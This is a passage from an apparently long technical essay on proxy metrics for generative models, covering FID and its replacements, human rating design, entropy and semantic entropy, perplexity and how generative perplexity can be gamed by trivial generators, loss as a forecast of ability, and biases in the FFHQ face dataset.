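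Anyone who knows about the beads can spot a StyleGAN3 face at once, despite its FID. Walton still thought that StyleGAN3 produced better images more often than StyleNAT did, so his ranking of the three matches the ranking by FID. But StyleNAT's FID is closer to StyleSwin's, while he thought its images looked closer to StyleGAN3's. This is one person's opinion of a few selected pictures, and Walton helped to design StyleNAT, so it is better evidence of what FID misses than of which generator is best.

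### Training a generator on the distance

ImageNet includes 50,000 validation images, real photographs kept apart from the training set. Yang and colleagues scored these photographs against the training set and got an FID of 1.68. Many recent generators have lower, and so better, scores, including one called BAR-L at 1.01. A lower score shows only that the means and covariances of the generated images' Inception features are closer to those of the training set. It does not show that generated images resemble photographs more than other photographs do, and people can still tell the generated images from real ones.

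Yang and colleagues investigated this by training generators directly on the Fréchet distance. A training step normally calculates how changing each of the generator's weights would affect the score on a batch of images, then adjusts the weights accordingly. This is impractical for FID, because a reliable score needs about 50,000 images and no ordinary training set-up can trace the effect of every weight on that many. A batch of 1,024 is too small to estimate the covariances of 2,048 features. When they trained pMF-B, a small generator that produces an image in a single pass, with batches of that size, its FID worsened from 3.31 to 3.84.

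They solved the problem by using many images for the statistics and few for the adjustment. One version of the method stores the features of the last 50,000 images. At each step, 1,024 new images replace the oldest ones, and the program computes the distance from the whole store but traces the effect of the weights through the new images only. The other version stores no images and keeps running averages instead:

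μ_new = 0.999 μ_old + 0.001 μ_batch

Here μ_batch is the list of feature means for the current batch. The program updates the average products of features in the same way and computes the covariances from them. With this version, the FID of pMF-B fell from 3.31 to 0.81.

The method works with any feature extractor, so Yang and colleagues could train copies of one generator on different features and see whether the copy with the best FID also had the best images. To compare the copies, they introduced a wider score, which averages six ratios, one for each of six extractors. Each ratio is the Fréchet distance between the generated images and the training set, divided by the distance between the validation images and the training set, so real validation images score exactly 1. The table shows pMF-B before and after training on the features of either Inception or SigLIP 2, a network trained on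 images paired with text. Lower is better throughout.

| | Before | Trained on Inception | Trained on SigLIP 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FID | 3.31 | 0.81 | 7.71 |
| Ratio with Inception-v3 | 1.98 | 0.48 | 4.60 |
| Ratio with ConvNeXt-v2 | 1.93 | 1.26 | 2.69 |
| Ratio with DINOv2 | 10.13 | 7.52 | 4.27 |
| Ratio with MAE | 13.81 | 8.51 | 9.09 |
| Ratio with SigLIP 2 | 31.03 | 26.02 | 3.61 |
| Ratio with CLIP | 23.30 | 21.07 | 10.84 |
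| Wider score (average ratio) | 13.70 | 10.81 | 5.85 |

Training on SigLIP features more than doubled FID and more than halved the wider score. Yang and colleagues judged that the objects in these images were better formed than those from the copy with the lowest FID. This judgement is based on their own inspection, because their vote among human raters did not include this pair. Some of the gain in the wider score is automatic, because SigLIP is one of the six extractors. Without Inception and SigLIP, the average ratio is still better for the copy trained on SigLIP (6.7) than for the copy trained on Inception (9.6). That advantage comes entirely from DINOv2 and CLIP, since the Inception copy scores slightly better on the other two extractors.

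In some cases, training on Inception features improved FID but worsened the wider score. The FID of a generator called JiT-B fell from 3.71 to 0.76, while its wider score rose from 15.65 to 22.48. However, the original JiT-B runs its network 200 times to make an image and the trained version runs it once, which could partly explain the worse wider score. The generator pMF-B is a cleaner case because it runs its network only once both before and after training. When Yang and colleagues stored 500,000 images instead of 50,000, most of the stored features came from outdated versions of the generator. FID still improved, from 3.31 to 1.22, but the wider score worsened from 13.70 to 17.67.

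They also ran a stress test, optimising Inception-based scores with steps 100 times larger than usual. The resulting generator had an FID of 2.09, better than at the start, and an Inception Score of 660, against 232 for real photographs. But its images had unnatural colours and obvious defects, and its wider score was 50.66.

These failures are not typical of the method. For all six generators in the pMF and iMF families, training on Inception features alone improved both FID and the wider score. Training on Inception, SigLIP and MAE features together gave the best results. Seventeen people cast 2,929 valid votes on pairs of image grids, and in all three families they preferred the generators trained this way to the originals. The strongest, pMF-H, reached an FID of 0.77 and a wider score of 1.89, but voters still preferred the real validation images. Three of its six ratios were below 1,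 so extractors other than Inception can also place generated images closer to the training set than real photographs are.

### The effect of the reference images

FID can improve or worsen as generated images get better, depending on the reference images. *Rethinking FID Through the Geometry of the Reference Dataset*, a paper on the programme of the 2026 ICML conference on machine learning, tested this by varying the number of denoising steps in one generator, Stable Diffusion 1.5, from 15 to 50. More steps generally raised the images' scores on ImageReward, a network trained to predict human preferences. FID also improved when the reference was either of two sets of faces, but it got worse with ImageNet and with COCO and Flickr30K, two collections of varied everyday photographs.

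The study measures the density and effective rank of each reference set. Density is high when each image's features lie close to those of its neighbours, and effective rank is high when the features spread over many independent directions. Density accounted for 71 per cent of the variation between datasets in how FID responded to extra steps, and effective rank for 66 per cent. These percentages are rough because there were only six datasets.

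A likely reason is that FID weights realism and variety differently depending on the reference set. The study compared FID with precision, which measures how well the generated images resemble real ones, and recall, which measures how much of the real variety they cover. FID followed precision more closely for faces but followed recall for varied photographs, where a small loss of variety could outweigh cleaner images. COCO was also the reference set in the Muse experiment, which may partly explain why FID ranked the two versions of Muse in the wrong order.

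A better extractor does not remove this effect. With DINOv2 features, density accounted for 83 per cent of the variation. The results could have other explanations, since Stable Diffusion may handle faces and everyday scenes differently, and ImageReward is itself a proxy for quality.

*Rethinking FID Through the Geometry of the Reference Dataset* recommends using FID with concentrated reference sets, such as the FFHQ faces. This is hard to reconcile with the results of Stein and colleagues, who found no strong correlation between Inception-based metrics and human judgement on the same faces. However, the first study changed the number of steps in a single generator, while Stein and colleagues compared generators of different designs, whose different biases can distort FID more.

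### Three replacements

Researchers have proposed several metrics to replace FID. Each removes some of its assumptions and adds others.

**CMMD.** Jayasumana and colleagues replaced both the extractor and the formula. Their metric, CMMD, uses features from CLIP and measures how similar pairs of images are:

k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖² / 2σ²)

The similarity k is 1 when two images have identical features and approaches 0 as the features move apart, at a rate set by the constant σ. CMMD takes the average similarity between two real images, adds the average similarity between two generated images, and subtracts twice the average similarity between a real and a generated image. If both sets come from the same distribution, the result is zero except for chance variation. The calculation does not require a Gaussian distribution, and its result does not depend systematically on the number of images.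 CMMD ranked the two versions of Muse as the raters did, giving the full version 0.721 and the shortened one 0.951.

The improvement probably comes more from CLIP than from the new formula. Jayasumana and colleagues also computed KID, an older metric that applies a similar formula to Inception features without assuming they follow a Gaussian distribution, and the shortened version scored better on it, as it had on FID. So CMMD mainly replaces one assumption about features with another. Stein and colleagues found that CLIP, which was trained on captioned images, mostly captures the main objects in a picture, and they suggest this is because captions seldom describe texture or fine detail.

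The value of σ is a second new assumption. If σ is much larger than the typical distance between images, the expression reduces to ‖μ_r − μ_g‖²/σ², which compares only the two means and ignores variety. Jayasumana and colleagues set σ to 10 and report that other values did not change the overall trends.

FID is computed without the prompts. *Evaluating Text-to-Image Synthesis with a Conditional Fréchet Distance* (Koo, Hernandez and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that draws a perfect cat when asked for a dog and a perfect dog when asked for a cat. The model's FID is close to 0 because the set as a whole contains the right animals. The paper's conditional distance is the average of the distances for each prompt. Suppose one feature is +1 for dogs and −1 for cats. Over the whole set, the real and generated images both have mean 0 and variance 1, so FID is 0. For each prompt,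 the real and generated values differ by 2, so the conditional distance is 2² = 4.

This removes the assumption that it doesn't matter which image belongs to which prompt. But a prompt often comes with only one real photograph, which isn't enough to estimate a mean and a covariance, so they are calculated from how image features vary with text features across the whole dataset. This calculation is based on the assumptions that the relation is linear and that the possible images for each prompt follow a Gaussian distribution. It also requires a second network to turn the prompts into numbers.

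In one test with nine generators and a set of real photographs, the conditional distance put 41 of the 45 pairs in the same order as human raters did, and FID put 39. In a group of newer models, the one people ranked first came fourth on the conditional distance and fifth on FID.

Yang and colleagues' score combines ratios from six networks, so it does not assume that a single network captures everything people notice. It still relies on the Gaussian fit, and it depends on which networks are chosen and how they are weighted. The weights are nominally equal, but larger ratios contribute more to the total. For pMF-B before training, SigLIP and CLIP together contributed two thirds of the total, and Inception contributed 2 per cent. A developer could therefore improve the score a great deal by improving only the SigLIP and CLIP ratios. Yang and colleagues say that the score should not replace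 human evaluation, and they held the vote partly to check that the score was not just another metric a generator could exploit.

### What raters are asked

Human ratings are a proxy too, and what they measure depends on the question. Stein and colleagues asked participants whether an image was real or fake, which directly tests whether it can pass for a photograph. The answers don't measure beauty, and they can't reveal a lack of variety, because each participant judged one image at a time. A generator that produced the same flawless photograph every time would score very well. A milder form of this occurred in the study, where one ImageNet generator fooled more people with a setting that made the images within each category more alike.

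Jayasumana and colleagues asked raters which of two images looked better, and a generated image can look better than a real photograph. Koo and colleagues found that people did not consistently prefer the real photograph to generated ones. A generator of glossy, well-lit scenes could therefore be preferred for its looks and still fail a test of realism. The raters in the Muse experiment agreed with one another almost perfectly, which shows that the question had a clear answer, but the developer may have wanted something other than better-looking images.

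How raters see the images also matters. Yang and colleagues showed people two grids of nine images and asked which had the higher visual fidelity. Stein and colleagues criticised a concurrent study for showing sets of images, because a single image can decide a rater's verdict on the whole set. They also criticised it for using raters who had no practice and did not know what the training images looked like. Experience can change raters' answers. Casual viewers rarely look at ears, for example, but Walton advises people to check the ears, eyes, neck and hair for signs of a fake.

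Collecting ratings is also slow and expensive, which is the main argument for keeping FID. Jayasumana and colleagues computed the distance for 30,000 images in about seven seconds once they had the features. Another laboratory with the same images and software will get the same score, whereas a new group of raters may answer differently. Koo and colleagues note that human preferences change over time and that one public voting site for image models no longer collects votes. The CMMD formula took less than a tenth of a second on the same task, however, so speed is not a reason to prefer FID to the newer metrics. FID's advantage over them is that its results can be compared with years of published scores.

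FID is also useful when the differences in quality are large. In a test with Stable Diffusion, Jayasumana and colleagues found that FID improved steadily during the early steps, while the images were still emerging from noise, and went wrong only in the last two of 100 steps. In a comparison by Koo and colleagues, FID put four text-to-image models in the same order as the voters on a public site, with SDXL first. However, the reference images were the voters' favourite for each prompt, and many of these were presumably SDXL's own, which weakens the evidence.

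FID may fail to reflect a difference that is obvious to raters. In the Muse experiment, nearly all the raters preferred the same images, but FID scored the others better by three points. At the low end of the scale, Yang and colleagues warn that images from their generator, which has an FID of 0.81, do not necessarily look better than images from generators that score between 1.0 and 1.5.

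## Entropy and perplexity as stand-ins for meaning and text quality

Readers can usually tell whether a paragraph makes sense, but nobody has a formula for measuring this, so researchers use scores calculated from a language model's probabilities as proxies for the truth of an answer, the quality of generated writing or the ability of a model. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every possible next token a probability. The scores are all based on entropy, a quantity that Claude Shannon introduced in 1948 to help engineers design telegraph and telephone systems.

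### Entropy without meaning

*A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (Shannon, 1948) describes the problem of communication as reproducing at one place a message chosen at another. The equipment has to work for every message the sender might choose, so its designer needs to know which messages are possible and how likely each one is, but not what they are about. Shannon called meaning "irrelevant to the engineering problem".

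The *surprise* of a message with probability p is −log₂ p bits. A message with probability 1/2 has a surprise of 1 bit, and one with probability 1/8 has a surprise of 3 bits. The entropy of a source is its average surprise:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Entropy, H, is 0 when one message is certain and reaches its maximum, log₂ n, when all n possible messages are equally likely. Shannon proved that, apart from the choice of unit, no other formula has three properties that a measure of uncertainty should have. One is that splitting a choice into two successive choices leaves the total uncertainty unchanged. No code can compress a source's output to fewer than H bits per message on average.

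The formula uses only probabilities, so it does not measure meaning. In "dog bites man", each word makes up a third of the text, which gives an entropy of log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits per word. "Man bites dog" has the same entropy because it contains the same words in the same proportions. A model that takes word order into account would assign the second sentence a lower probability, but only because people write it less often. Statements with opposite meanings can also carry the same amount of information. If a jury is equally likely to convict and to acquit, "guilty" and "not guilty" each carry one bit.

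Text has the highest entropy when its characters are random and equally likely. For 26 letters and a space, that is log₂ 27 = 4.75 bits per character. Shannon's sample of such text begins "XFOML RXKHRJFFJUJ". He estimated that ordinary English is about 50 per cent redundant, counting only patterns that span up to about eight letters, so its entropy is roughly 2.4 bits per character. If entropy were used to measure meaning, gibberish would score about twice as high as prose. Low entropy doesn't indicate meaning either, since a source that repeats one letter forever has an entropy of 0. The mathematician Warren Weaver, in *Brief Excerpts from Warren Weaver’s Introduction*, warns that a message full of meaning and pure nonsense can carry the same amount of information.

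Shannon also produced text that imitates the statistics of English. When he chose each word according to how often it follows the previous one, he got "THE HEAD AND IN FRONTAL ATTACK ON AN ENGLISH WRITER". Most stretches of four words would fit into a sensible sentence, but the passage as a whole doesn't make sense. Modern language models use much longer contexts, and their text usually makes sense, but its entropy doesn't show whether it does.

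### Counting what a sentence rules out

In *An Outline of a Theory of Semantic Information* (1952), the philosophers Carnap and Bar-Hillel complained that people kept drawing conclusions about meaning from a theory that does not address it. They proposed a separate measure, in which a sentence is more informative the more possible states of the world it rules out.

Their running example is a census of three people, a, b and c, which records only whether each is male or female and young or old. Each person can be in one of four conditions, so the community has 4³ = 64 possible states. One measure of a sentence's information is the share of these states it rules out. Another is −log₂ of the share it allows. The table shows both for the simplest case, in which all 64 states have equal weight.

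| Sentence | States allowed | Share ruled out | Information in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| a is male or female | 64 | 0 | 0 |
| a is female | 32 | 50% | 1 |
| a is a young man and b is a young woman | 4 | 94% | 4 |
| a is female and not female | 0 | 100% | infinite |

The measure in bits has the same form as Shannon's surprise, but it uses the probability that the world is as a sentence describes it, instead of the probability that somebody sends the sentence.

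In the last row of the table, a contradiction carries more information than any other sentence. This odd result follows from the rule that a sentence carries at least as much information as anything it implies. That rule is hard to give up, and in standard logic a contradiction implies every sentence. Carnap and Bar-Hillel accepted the result because their concept of information does not require truth, and a contradiction claims too much to be true. The philosopher Luciano Floridi avoids it by requiring information to be true. Fresco and Michael, in *Information and veridicality*, reject that requirement. They argue that the result looks paradoxical only to people who make certain assumptions, such as that "information" and "informativeness" mean the same thing.

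Mathematical truths such as "17 × 19 = 323" carry no information on this measure, because Carnap and Bar-Hillel imagined an ideal receiver who already knows all of logic and mathematics. They acknowledged that a real person may learn a good deal from such a sentence, and described their theory as a simplification, like the ideal gas in physics.

The larger obstacle to using the theory on real text is its limited formal language. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Semantic Conceptions of Information* identifies it as monadic predicate logic, which can assign a property to one individual but cannot state a relation between two. It therefore cannot distinguish "dog bites man" from "man bites dog", because biting is a relation. Even in the census, "a is female" and "a is male" both carry one bit, because the number measures how much a sentence rules out, not which states it rules out.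 Nobody could list the possible states of the world needed to score a newspaper article, so the measure cannot be applied to one.

### Semantic entropy

In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) brought meaning into the entropy calculation without representing it, by judging only whether two sentences mean the same thing. They wanted to detect *confabulations*, which are wrong answers that change arbitrarily when someone repeats the question. For example, a model asked for the target of the drug sotorasib sometimes gave the correct protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes the incorrect G12D.

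1. Sample several answers to the same question. Farquhar and colleagues used ten.
2. Put two answers in the same group if each one implies the other. A language model or a specialised program makes this judgement.
3. Add up the probabilities of the answers in each group, and compute the entropy of the groups.

Suppose a model is asked for the capital of France and answers "Paris" 50 per cent of the time, "It's Paris" 30 per cent and "Lyon" 20 per cent. The entropy over wordings is 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 1.74 + 0.2 × 2.32 = 1.49 bits. The first two answers mean the same thing, so grouping the answers by meaning gives probabilities of 80 and 20 per cent, and the semantic entropy is 0.72 bits. About half of the original uncertainty was about wording.

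Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on five sets of questions and six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They measured how often a randomly chosen wrong answer scored higher than a randomly chosen right one, where guessing would give 0.5. Semantic entropy reached 0.790, ordinary entropy 0.691, and a classifier trained on examples of right and wrong answers 0.687. Semantic entropy also worked on longer text. For biographies written by GPT-4, they split each text into separate claims, generated questions that each claim would answer, and measured how much new answers to those questions varied in meaning.

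The method depends on how answers are grouped, and the grouping can be too strict. Asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, a model sometimes answered "1 October 1998" and sometimes "1998". The year doesn't imply the full date, so the program put the answers in different groups and wrongly flagged a confabulation, though whether the two answers are equivalent depends on why someone wants to know.

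Errors that a model repeats every time are a more serious problem. If a model learned a common misconception from its training data and gives it in ten out of ten answers, all the answers fall into one group and the semantic entropy is zero, as it would be for a well-known fact. Farquhar and colleagues state that their method does not guarantee factual accuracy. In Neth's terms, semantic entropy is a correlated proxy for error, since it detects only errors that come with inconsistent answers.

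### When a consistent answer is probably right

*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) reports that how often a model's confident answers are wrong depends on how the model was made. The paper samples many answers to each question, groups them by meaning, and defines the model's semantic confidence as the share of answers in the largest group. A model is *semantically calibrated* if this confidence matches its accuracy. For example, among questions with a confidence of 70 per cent, the most common answer should be right 70 per cent of the time.

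Developers first train a language model to predict text, which yields a base model. Nobody trains it to be calibrated over meanings, but Nakkiran and colleagues explain why calibration should emerge anyway. Suppose the model has a confidence of 70 per cent on a large group of questions but is right on only 60 per cent of them. If we count only whether the favoured meaning is right, the model's average surprise at the truth is

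−0.6 log₂ 0.7 − 0.4 log₂ 0.3 = 1.00 bits.

A confidence of 60 per cent would reduce the average surprise to 0.97 bits. Training changes the network to reduce its surprise at real text, so it should find such an easy improvement. But the network has to adjust its first token accordingly, so it must be able to predict, before it begins an answer, how its answers will divide among meanings.

Nakkiran and colleagues proved that a model is calibrated exactly when no improvement of this kind remains. They assume that training finds all the easy improvements, which they consider plausible but did not prove. The evidence comes from more than 650 experiments with models of up to 72 billion parameters. Nearly all the base models that answered in a word or a sentence were well calibrated, and small models were as well calibrated as large ones.

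Further training often destroyed this calibration. Models trained to follow instructions were typically overconfident. Direct Preference Optimization teaches a model to favour preferred answers over rejected ones. In a comparison of three versions of one Mistral model, the version trained this way was badly calibrated, while the two trained only to predict text did better. Step-by-step reasoning also disrupted calibration on mathematics problems, because a model can rarely predict its final answer before working through the problem. Base models that reasoned step by step were underconfident on these problems. On school-level questions, their most common answer was nearly always right but made up well under 100 per cent of the samples.

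When a base model gives short answers to familiar kinds of question, a semantic entropy of zero is good evidence that the answer is right. It is weaker evidence for the chatbots most people use, which have had further training. For a model that reasons step by step, the majority answer can be correct even when semantic entropy is high.

### Compression and understanding

Since entropy sets the limit of compression, efficient compression might seem to be a sign of understanding. A concept such as "bird" compresses facts about thousands of species into one word. Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025), in *From Tokens to Thoughts*, compared the way people and more than 40 language models group 1,049 everyday items. The human data came from psychological experiments of the 1970s, in which people sorted items into categories such as furniture and rated how typical each one was. For the models, Shani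 and colleagues took the list of numbers with which each network represents a word and used a standard program, k-means, to group words with similar numbers. They scored both sets of groups with

L = I + D,

where lower is better. I is the number of bits that an item's group reveals about which item it is, so it is low when there are few, large groups. With 16 items in four equal groups, for example, I is 2 bits. D is the average squared distance between an item's numbers and the centre of its group, so it is low when the members of each group are similar.

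The models' groups scored better than the human categories in every comparison. They also matched the human categories fairly well, with an agreement of about 0.55 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. But the models' numbers reflected little of the structure within a category. For example, people rate a robin as a more typical bird than a penguin, but most models' numbers had a correlation below 0.2 with such ratings. The compression score also correlated only weakly (−0.20) with results on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.

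Shani and colleagues conclude that models favour compression while people keep richer distinctions. Part of the models' advantage comes from the method, because k-means chooses groups to make D small, whereas nobody chose the human categories with D in mind. This bias doesn't affect the weak results on typicality and MMLU, which are enough to show that a good compression score is poor evidence of understanding.

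### From entropy to perplexity

Entropy describes one source. *Cross-entropy* involves two, because it is the average surprise of a model R at text from a source P:

H(P, R) = −Σ P(x) log R(x) = H(P) + D(P‖R)

The sum runs over all possible texts x. H(P) is the entropy of the source, the average surprise that remains even with a perfect model. D(P‖R), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the extra surprise caused by differences between R's probabilities and P's. It is 0 if they are identical and positive otherwise.

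*Perplexity* is the exponential of the cross-entropy per token. A perplexity of 20 means the model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among 20 equally likely tokens. Psychologists use the surprise of single words as a measure of the mental effort of reading.

Researchers traditionally compare language models by measuring perplexity on *held-out* text, which people wrote and the models did not see in training. P is then human writing. If every model gets the same text divided into the same tokens, H(P) does not vary between models. Any difference in perplexity then comes from D(P‖R), so a lower perplexity means a closer fit to human text.

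This doesn't work well for diffusion language models, which fill in or refine many tokens at once instead of writing from left to right. Many different sequences of refinements can lead to the same text, and the probability of the text is the sum over all of them, which nobody can compute in practice. Researchers therefore turn the test round. They let the new model, G, generate text, and measure how surprising an older model, usually GPT-2 Large, finds it. The result is called *generative perplexity*, and it is the exponential, per token, of

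H(G, R) = H(G) + D(G‖R).

*Hacking Generative Perplexity* (Franca and Tong, 2026) shows how much this exchange changes. H(G) is the entropy of the generator being tested, so it differs from one generator to the next. A generator's score can improve because its text matches the scorer's distribution more closely, which lowers D, or because its text is less varied, which lowers H(G). The score gives only the total of the two, so it doesn't show which one fell.

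Suppose a language has only two texts, the single words "yes" and "no". People use each half the time, but the scoring model has learned probabilities of 75 per cent for "yes" and 25 per cent for "no".

| Generator | Its own entropy | Divergence from the scorer | Sum in bits | Generative perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always writes "yes" | 0 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 1.33 |
| Copies the scorer, 75/25 | 0.81 | 0 | 0.81 | 1.75 |
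| Matches people, 50/50 | 1 | 0.21 | 1.21 | 2.31 |

Lower scores are supposed to be better, so the generator that matches people ranks last and the one that always writes the same word ranks first. This would happen with any scorer that assigns some texts a higher probability than others. The sum is the average of −log R(x) over the generator's texts, and an average cannot be lower than its smallest term. A generator therefore gets the lowest possible score by always writing the text to which the scorer assigns the highest probability.

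The divergence adds to the problem because D(G‖R) averages over generated text, while D(P‖R) averages over human text. Suppose half of all human articles are about sport and half about the weather. A model that gives sports articles almost no probability will have very high perplexity on held-out text, but generative perplexity does not penalize a generator for leaving out sport and writing only about the weather.

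### Nonsense that scores well

Researchers knew that repetitive text could get a low generative perplexity, so they also began to report the entropy of each generated text's token frequencies, averaged over all the texts. A text that repeats a few words has low entropy. But this measure is unaffected by word order, so "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" get the same value. It also doesn't show whether the generator writes the same text every time.

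Franca and Tong built four generators that exploit these gaps. The generators use only counts of common words and phrases, with no neural network or training.

- *Top-k* draws every token at random from the k most common ones.
- *Mirror* does the same for half the text and then copies that half.
- *Periodic* lists the k most common tokens in order of frequency and goes through the list again and again, so it always produces the same text.
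- *Phrase bank* strings together common five-token phrases at random.

The comparison between these generators and trained models uses OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. The table includes MAUVE, a metric that compares a set of generated texts with a set of real ones and is close to 1 when the two sets are similar.

| Source of the text | Generative perplexity | Word entropy (nats) | MAUVE |
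|---|---|---|---|
| Real web pages | 17.1 | 5.48 | 1.000 |
| CoBit-M (trained) | 19.3 | 5.39 | 0.307 |
| Periodic, 400 tokens | 19.6 | 5.93 | 0.004 |
| Plaid (trained) | 20.7 | 5.32 | 0.896 |
| Mirror, 5,000 tokens | 40.8 | 5.20 | 0.006 |
| Phrase bank, 5,000 phrases | 60.7 | 4.63 | 0.010 |
| Top-k, 64 tokens | 99.9 | 3.78 | 0.004 |
| MDLM (trained) | 110.5 | 5.64 | 0.827 |

Periodic repeats a list of 400 tokens that begins with a comma, "the", a full stop, "to" and "of". It beat 11 of the 12 trained generators in the study on perplexity, including Plaid, which has 1.3 billion parameters and writes fluent English. It also had the highest word entropy of all, because it uses its 400 tokens almost equally often. Its perplexity is probably low because each 1,024-token text goes through the list about two and a half times, so after the first round GPT-2 can predict each token from the previous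 one. Shorter lists lowered the perplexity further, to between 4.73 and 7.14, with word entropies in the same range as those of the trained models. Real text has a perplexity of 17.1.

The other three generators did less well. Mirror beat seven of the trained models and just stayed within their range of word entropy. Phrase bank and Top-k had noticeably lower word entropy than any trained model on this dataset, so a careful researcher would have caught them. The case against generative perplexity rests mainly on Periodic and Mirror, but one generator that always writes the same meaningless text and passes both checks is enough to refute the claim that passing them shows quality.

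The problem also occurs in trained models. CoBit-M had the lowest generative perplexity of the 12 models but ranked last on average across six metrics that compare sets of texts. MDLM's perplexity was almost six times higher, but its texts were much closer to real ones. When CoBit-M used more refinement steps, its perplexity improved while its texts became more alike and moved further from the data. A developer who relied on generative perplexity would have wrongly concluded that the texts were steadily improving.

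Subtracting H(G) would fix this by leaving only the divergence, but nobody can estimate H(G) from a realistic number of texts. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, so many texts are possible that 1,024 samples from a varied generator will almost all be different. The simplest estimate of the entropy would then be about log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits, whether the generator can produce thousands of texts or billions.

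Franca and Tong also tried a rougher correction, which adjusts perplexity for how much the token at each position varies between samples. Periodic lost its advantage because its tokens never vary. But Mirror then beat every trained diffusion model, because its tokens vary at each position and the correction doesn't account for the copied half.

Franca and Tong recommend using several kinds of evidence together, including the judgement of a strong language model that compares texts in pairs. Three of the four judges they tried placed all four nonsense generators below every trained model. But these judges compare only individual texts, so a generator that endlessly repeated one excellent paragraph would win. Franca and Tong therefore add measures of variety and metrics that compare whole sets of texts, including a new one based on compression. It fits one compression program to real text and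 another to generated text, then counts the extra bits each program needs for the other kind. The excess was 0.08 bits per byte for Plaid and almost 4 for Periodic. The best trained model still varied by metric, and four different generators each came first on at least one metric.

### What held-out perplexity predicts

Perplexity on held-out human text has none of these faults, because its formula doesn't include the generator's own entropy. But it measures how well a model fits human text, and people usually want to know how well the model writes. *FACE*, by Yang, Yuan and colleagues, points out that a model with low perplexity can still write badly, because the quality of its text also depends on how tokens are picked from the model's probabilities. Held-out perplexity is computed without generating any text, so it cannot detect a bad method for picking tokens.

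Developers often use *loss*, the cross-entropy per token whose exponential is perplexity, to forecast how well a model will perform tasks. Loss falls smoothly as they use more computing power for training. But Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, found that it is a poor predictor of which of several different models is better at hard problems. They measured the loss of 18 reasoning models from six families on 10 million tokens of web text, then compared the resulting order with the models' scores on six difficult benchmarks in mathematics, science, general knowledge and programming. The average rank correlation was 0.36, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. The highest correlation on any benchmark was 0.54, and on three others it was 0.25.

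A likely reason is that these models had gone through different kinds of training after they learned to predict text. Such training can make a model much better at mathematics without making it any better at predicting web pages.

Patel and colleagues built a better proxy from worked solutions written by three strong models. They fed each solution to the model under test and recorded its predictions at every token, without asking it to solve anything. The idea is that a model that cannot find a solution may still give high probability to the crucial steps when they appear in its context. Ten measurements, such as whether the solution's next token is among the model's five most likely ones, combined with eight ways of weighting the tokens, gave 80 scores. Patel and colleagues trained a program on four benchmarks to combine the scores into a ranking, then tested it on the other two. The rank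 correlation averaged 0.81 over all such splits.

The comparison with loss is somewhat uneven, because the combined proxy was fitted to real benchmark results, including those of many of the models it later ranked, and loss was not. The best single score, which was also selected using benchmark results, reached 0.54, and a combination of three reached 0.78. Using relevant text alone did not help. An earlier method, rBridge, which also uses worked solutions but relies on a weighted cross-entropy, reached only 0.33. So most of the gain came from combining several measurements, and cross-entropy does not capture much of the information in them.

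Loss can also mislead within a single training run, where the models differ only in how long they have trained. Patel (2026), in *Forecasting How Good a Language Model Will Be*, gives the example of forecasting a model's accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, from early in its training. A forecast based on loss was off by about 9 percentage points, and one based on the new proxy was off by 0.3.

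### Small differences in loss, large differences in use

Even when loss ranks models correctly, the size of a difference is hard to interpret. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, a study from the MIT FutureTech group, use a simple model to connect loss with success. If an answer is T tokens long, and a mistake on any token ruins it, the chance of a correct answer is roughly

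accuracy = e^(−LT),

where L is the part of the loss that a better model could remove, in nats per token. Suppose one model has an L of 0.010 and another an L of 0.005. Their perplexities differ by only half a per cent. On answers of 100 tokens, the first model is right 37 per cent of the time and the second 61 per cent. On answers of 1,000 tokens, the figures are 0.005 per cent and 0.7 per cent, so the second model succeeds about 150 times as often. Real mistakes are not independent, and models can correct some of them, but the example shows why a tiny gain in perplexity can matter a great deal for long tasks.

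Fogelson and colleagues ask whether cheap models will catch up with the most expensive ones. They compare a developer whose spending on training stays constant with one whose spending grows exponentially, and assume that both benefit from better chips and algorithms. Both models' losses fall towards the same floor, so the gap in loss eventually closes. They prove that the gap also closes on every metric with an upper limit, including any benchmark scored from 0 to 100 per cent, as long as more computing power never lowers the score.

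Other metrics have no upper limit, such as the *task horizon*, the length of the tasks that a model completes half the time. If a task consists of independent steps, the horizon is roughly 0.69 divided by the error rate per step. In the table's invented example, the cheap model's error rate falls tenfold and the expensive model's falls a hundredfold.

| | Cheap model | Expensive model |
|---|---|---|
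| Error rate per step, now | 1% | 0.1% |
| Success on a ten-step task, now | 90.4% | 99.0% |
| Task horizon, now | 69 steps | 693 steps |
| Error rate per step, later | 0.1% | 0.001% |
| Success on a ten-step task, later | 99.0% | 99.99% |
| Task horizon, later | 693 steps | about 69,000 steps |

On ten-step tasks, the gap shrinks from almost 9 percentage points to 1, while the expensive model's task horizon grows from ten times the other model's to a hundred times. Both rows follow from the same error rates. A programmer who checks the work after every short task will soon hardly notice the difference between the models, but one who hands over whole projects will notice it more and more.

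The choice of metric can therefore decide a question of policy. Some governments restrict exports of advanced chips to keep a rival's AI behind their own. If the capability they worry about has an upper limit, such as reliably carrying out one fixed task, Fogelson and colleagues expect the restrictions only to delay the rival. If the capability has no upper limit, the restrictions could preserve a lasting lead. A chart of falling loss would show the gap closing in both cases.

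## Datasets as stand-ins for the visible world and for language

FID needs a reference set of photographs, and perplexity needs a sample of human text. Models scored with these metrics also learn from a collected sample (Walton's Ω), which their developers assume resembles the target.

A dataset can come to differ from what it stands in for at four stages. People record only part of the world, developers collect only some of those records, filters remove some of what was collected, and people label the rest.

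### Portraits in place of faces

Flickr-Faces-HQ (FFHQ), a standard dataset for training face generators, contains 70,000 photographs. Some of its gaps come from the way people take pictures. *Efficient Geometry-aware 3D Generative Adversarial Networks* (2021) reports that people in FFHQ who face the camera are more likely to be smiling than people who look away, probably because they know someone is photographing them.

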